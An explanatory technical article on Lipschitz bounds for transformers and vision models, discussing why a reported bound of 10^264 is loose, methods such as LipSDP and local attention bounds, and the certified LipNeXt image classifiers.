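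None of the lower figures is a bound for all inputs. The maximum of 160 comes from a single batch. Other text might produce larger activations, and so might embedding vectors that match no token, which a global bound must also cover. The figure of 10^106 can limit the slope only at inputs whose activations stay below 160, and it is probably still far too high for those inputs because it keeps every other worst-case assumption.

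### Worst cases that rarely coincide

The calculation assumes that the directions in which successive layers stretch most line up, so that every matrix acts with its full norm. If the matrices at ceiling 16 stretched the relevant vectors by only a factor of 8, the estimate would fall to 10^137, the same as for ceiling 8. With a factor of 2, it would be 10^7. Most of the exponent could therefore come from a modest difference between each matrix's norm and the amount it actually stretches those vectors.

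The calculation also bounds each attention block separately, assuming that the largest activations and the steepest response occur together. These are hard to combine because a token's output responds most strongly when its attention is split evenly between tokens with opposite values. Those values average to nearly zero, so the attention block adds almost nothing to the size of that token's activations. To reach the worst case, other tokens' activations would have to grow at the maximum rate in all 12 blocks while this token's attention stayed evenly split between them.

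The last step of the attention theorem also loosens the bound, to a lesser extent, by replacing three coefficients with the largest of them. Keeping them separate reduces the bound for an attention block by about a third when the inputs are large. Over 12 blocks, this would remove about two of the 274 orders of magnitude.

At ceiling 1, the bound should be much tighter. Each residual connection passes on 23/24 of its input, so if the blocks contributed nothing, a change in the embeddings would reach the output matrix at (23/24)²⁴, or about 36%, of its original size. The bound allows 100%. The blocks could cancel part of the change and the output matrix could shrink it, but there is no reason to expect the bound to exceed actual behaviour by many orders of magnitude.

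### The scale of the output

A Lipschitz bound is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the output, because rescaling the logits changes the bound but not the predictions (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021, *Pay attention to your loss*). In exact arithmetic, dividing the logits of the ceiling-16 model by 10^264 would reduce its bound to 1 and leave its accuracy at 39.5%. Its probabilities would be almost uniform and its loss would be about 10.8, but multiplying the logits by 10^264 would restore the original probabilities.

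The ratio between the lead of the top logit and the bound is more informative, because rescaling changes both equally. The transformers' bound applies to the RMS norm of about 50,000 logits, so a small RMS change could be concentrated in just two of them. If the top logit leads by m and the bound is K, the predicted token cannot change as long as every token's embedding moves by less than

m/(K√(2 × 50,000)) ≈ m/(316K).

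When the embeddings have norm at most 1, a lead of 5 and a bound of 10 guarantee the result against disturbances up to about 0.0016. With the same lead and a bound of 10^264, the limit is about 10^−266.

Changes to text are much larger than this. Replacing a word replaces its embedding, and two unrelated vectors of norm 1 are typically about √2, or 1.41, apart. A Lipschitz bound of 10 then allows the logits to change by up to 14.1 in RMS norm. The logits of the ceiling-1 model have norm at most about 8, so any two outputs can differ by at most about 16. For a typical word swap, the Lipschitz bound is therefore only slightly tighter than the limit set by the size of the logits.

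Inserting or deleting a word is no easier to cover, because it shifts all later tokens by one position, so most positions receive a different embedding. A small bound on embeddings is more useful against small continuous disturbances, such as noise added to the vectors.

### Different bounds for the same accuracies

The thesis by Newhouse, dated May 2025, two months before the paper appeared, gave larger bounds.

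| Model | Accuracy | Bound in the thesis | Bound in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare transformer | 60% | 4 | below 2 |
| 145 million parameters, small bound | 21% | 600 | 10 |
| 145 million parameters, matching the baseline | 39.4% | 10^274 | 10^264 |

Newhouse's abstract does not state whether the models or the method of calculation changed in between. Using measured weight norms instead of their ceilings could explain the last row, because norms slightly below 16 would lower the estimate to 10^264.

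That switch cannot explain the fall from 600 to 10 if the earlier model also had a ceiling of 1, because the current method gives a bound of about 8 for any matrices at or below that ceiling. A higher ceiling, a larger logit scale or a looser formula could explain it. With the same logit scale, a ceiling of about 1.55 would give roughly 600.

Lowering the bound from 600 to 10 matters more in practice than lowering it from 10^274 to 10^264. The first change makes the guaranteed safe disturbance 60 times larger, while neither 10^274 nor 10^264 gives a usable guarantee.

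### Bounding several layers together

Newhouse and colleagues multiplied and added the bounds of individual components for simplicity, and left tighter methods to future work. One that they cite comes from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, LipSDP, relies on the limited slope of activation functions. ReLU, for example, has a slope between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δz and its output by Δy, then Δy lies between 0 and Δz, so

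Δy · (Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight and adds them together. It then searches for the weights that prove the smallest ρ for which

‖change in output‖² ≤ ρ · ‖change in input‖².

The Lipschitz bound is √ρ. The search for ρ is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Computers can solve such problems reliably when they are small.

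With a ReLU between the earlier two matrices that undo each other, where the first doubles one entry and halves the next, multiplying the norms still gives a bound of 4. LipSDP gives the second neuron's inequality 16 times the weight of the first's and proves a bound of 1, which is the true constant. It succeeds because it accounts for which neuron carries each change from one matrix to the next.

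LipSDP covers feed-forward networks, so in a transformer it could tighten the bounds of the MLPs but not those of attention. The MLPs directly contribute only 12 orders of magnitude. However, an MLP without biases maps zero to zero, so its Lipschitz bound also limits how much it can enlarge activations. If LipSDP halved the bound of every MLP at ceiling 16, the estimate would fall by about 38 orders of magnitude, from 10^274 to 10^236. Three of those orders would come from the MLPs' own factors and the other 35 from smaller inputs to attention.

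Network size is the main obstacle to computing tighter bounds. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of any method guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but even its faster variants handle much smaller networks than multiplying norms does. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's one large matrix condition into smaller ones without losing accuracy. This helps more in deeper networks, so it would help little with a transformer's MLPs, which have only one hidden layer each.

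Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off, and each pattern of active neurons makes the network a different linear function. The exact constant is the largest norm among the functions that some input can produce. A layer of 256 neurons has up to 2^256 patterns, or about 10^77, and no known method avoids an enormous search in the worst case.

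### The factor of one half for softmax

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in a family of norms that includes Euclidean length and the largest entry. Many researchers had assumed that the constant was 1. Luo and colleagues confirmed the value of 1/2 for Euclidean length with their own proof and numerical tests.

Halving the bound of each of 12 attention blocks would reduce the total bound by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096. Nair obtains roughly this reduction for LipsFormer by removing a factor of 2 from the main terms of its attention bound. A reduction of this size would lower LipsFormer's reported bound only from about 10^129 to about 10^125.

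Nair's result would not tighten the bound for the Lipschitz transformers. It measures the scores and the attention weights in the same norm, whereas the theorem for these transformers compares the largest change in a score with the sum of the changes in the weights. Suppose two tokens each have weight 1/2. Raising one score by a small amount ε and lowering the other by ε changes each weight by ε/2, so the changes in the weights sum to ε. The constant for this pair of norms therefore cannot be smaller than 1, the value the theorem already uses.

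### Attention near a particular input

Studying attention around one input at a time tightens the bound the most. A local Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope at a given input, and the global constant is the largest local one.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) measured local Lipschitz constants in the attention layers of pretrained BERT and GPT-2. On real text, the constants grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, n. On inputs built to be as sensitive as possible, they grew as √n, which matches the theoretical worst case. At these rates, going from 10 tokens to 1,000 multiplies the constant by about 3.2 on real text and by 10 on the worst-case inputs. Even a single attention layer is therefore less sensitive on real text than in the worst case, and the gap widens with length.

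Castin and colleagues' general bound for attention would not shrink the transformers' estimate much, because it also grows with the square of the activations' size. But they also prove that when activations are very large and the number of tokens is fixed, the local Lipschitz constant stops depending on the activations' size, except on a negligible set of inputs.

As the three-token example shows, larger activations spread the attention scores farther apart, so one token gets almost all the weight and a small change in the scores barely affects the result. Attention stays sensitive only where two or more tokens nearly tie for the top score. The 221 orders of magnitude from activation growth require near-ties in every attention block, because activations as large as the calculation allows would otherwise make attention almost completely insensitive.

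Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, turn this effect into a formula. If the two largest attention weights for a token are p₁ and p₂, the local Lipschitz constant of softmax in Euclidean length is at most

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

- With two weights of 1/2, the limit is 0.5, the largest possible value.
- With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02.
- With equal weights on 1,000 tokens, it is 0.001.

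In a large vision transformer, this formula overestimated the exact value by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier formula. Yudin and colleagues multiply it by the sizes of the weights and tokens to bound a whole attention layer, and they report that this bound is tighter than earlier ones on several vision models. They also use the formula in training to penalize sensitive attention patterns, which made entire image classifiers less sensitive and more robust to attacks.

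In the max-token norm, if a token's largest attention weight p is at least 1/2, the constant of 1 that the transformers' theorem uses for softmax becomes 4p(1 − p), according to a calculation for this reference. For p = 0.99, this is about 0.04. If attention were that concentrated for every token in all 12 blocks, softmax's contribution to the bound would fall by almost 17 orders of magnitude. Spreading attention evenly over many tokens would lower the constant in Euclidean length but not in this norm, because a disturbance could raise half of the scores and lower the other half.

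A local bound holds only near the input for which it was calculated. To guarantee anything about a disturbance of a given size, one also has to show that no ties arise within that distance of the input. This would give a separate certificate for each text, instead of one bound that the designer chooses before training.

### A certified vision model without attention

Another approach is to build the network so that multiplying norms is not loose in the first place. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, did this for image classifiers of 1 to 2 billion parameters, all with a Lipschitz bound of 1. Each part of a LipNeXt block preserves distances, at least between nearby inputs:

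- **Weight matrices** are orthogonal, which means that all their singular values equal 1.
- **Spatial shifts** replace attention. They move a small fraction of each position's features to the neighbouring positions, so information spreads without any multiplication of queries by keys.
- **The nonlinearity** takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged, so its slope is always 1 or −1.

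A small change therefore keeps exactly its original size as it passes through the stack of blocks, in every direction and for every image, except where an entry is exactly zero before the absolute value. For this stack, the proved bound, the true constant and the local sensitivity all equal 1, so it has neither of the two gaps that make the transformers' bound hard to interpret.

The optimizer keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by a small rotation instead of adding an update to it. Computing the rotation exactly is slow, but training steps are small enough that a few terms of its series suffice. The optimizer removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data by setting every singular value back to 1. These models also trained stably in bfloat16, whereas an earlier certified design sometimes overflowed.

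The 2-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly. For 41.2% of images, the prediction was both correct and certified, meaning proved not to change under any disturbance with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255. Changing a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps is a disturbance of that length. The best earlier design without extra training data reached 49.3% and 37.6% on these two measures. A second 2-billion-parameter model, trained for the larger distance of 1, classified 41.0% of images correctly, and 22.4% of its predictions were both correct and certified.

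The guarantee still reduces accuracy considerably. LipsFormer, which does not certify its predictions, reached 81.6% on ImageNet. But accuracy and certified accuracy both improved as LipNeXt grew, so a small Lipschitz bound does not by itself prevent a large network from being useful. Orthogonal matrices also look better in LipNeXt than in the earlier experiments, where forcing all singular values to be equal reduced accuracy. They make LipNeXt's bound tight, so it can certify more predictions.

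LipNeXt's design would be hard to transfer to language. A shift moves information by one position per block, so 32 blocks carry it at most 32 positions, and always in the same pattern. Attention can connect words hundreds of positions apart, and which words it connects depends on their content. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson avoided attention because its Lipschitz constant is difficult to control, and they tested LipNeXt only on images.

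### Missing measurements

Measuring how sensitive the transformers are on real text would be fairly simple. Standard software can calculate how a small change in a text's embeddings affects the logits, and an iterative search can find a direction in which the effect is large. The result would be a lower bound on the true constant, and repeating the search over many texts would show how much sensitivity varies between them.

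Newhouse and colleagues do not report how far the bound lies above actual sensitivity for any of their transformers. They tested deliberately altered inputs only on two small image classifiers. The transformers' small activations are at best indirect evidence that the bound is loose, because a function can have small outputs and still be steep. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000.

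The project's data release, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, makes these measurements possible for the small models but contains none of the models with 145 million parameters. Testing the model with the bound of 10^264 would require retraining it. The training logs include the full source code, and the original runs took only minutes.
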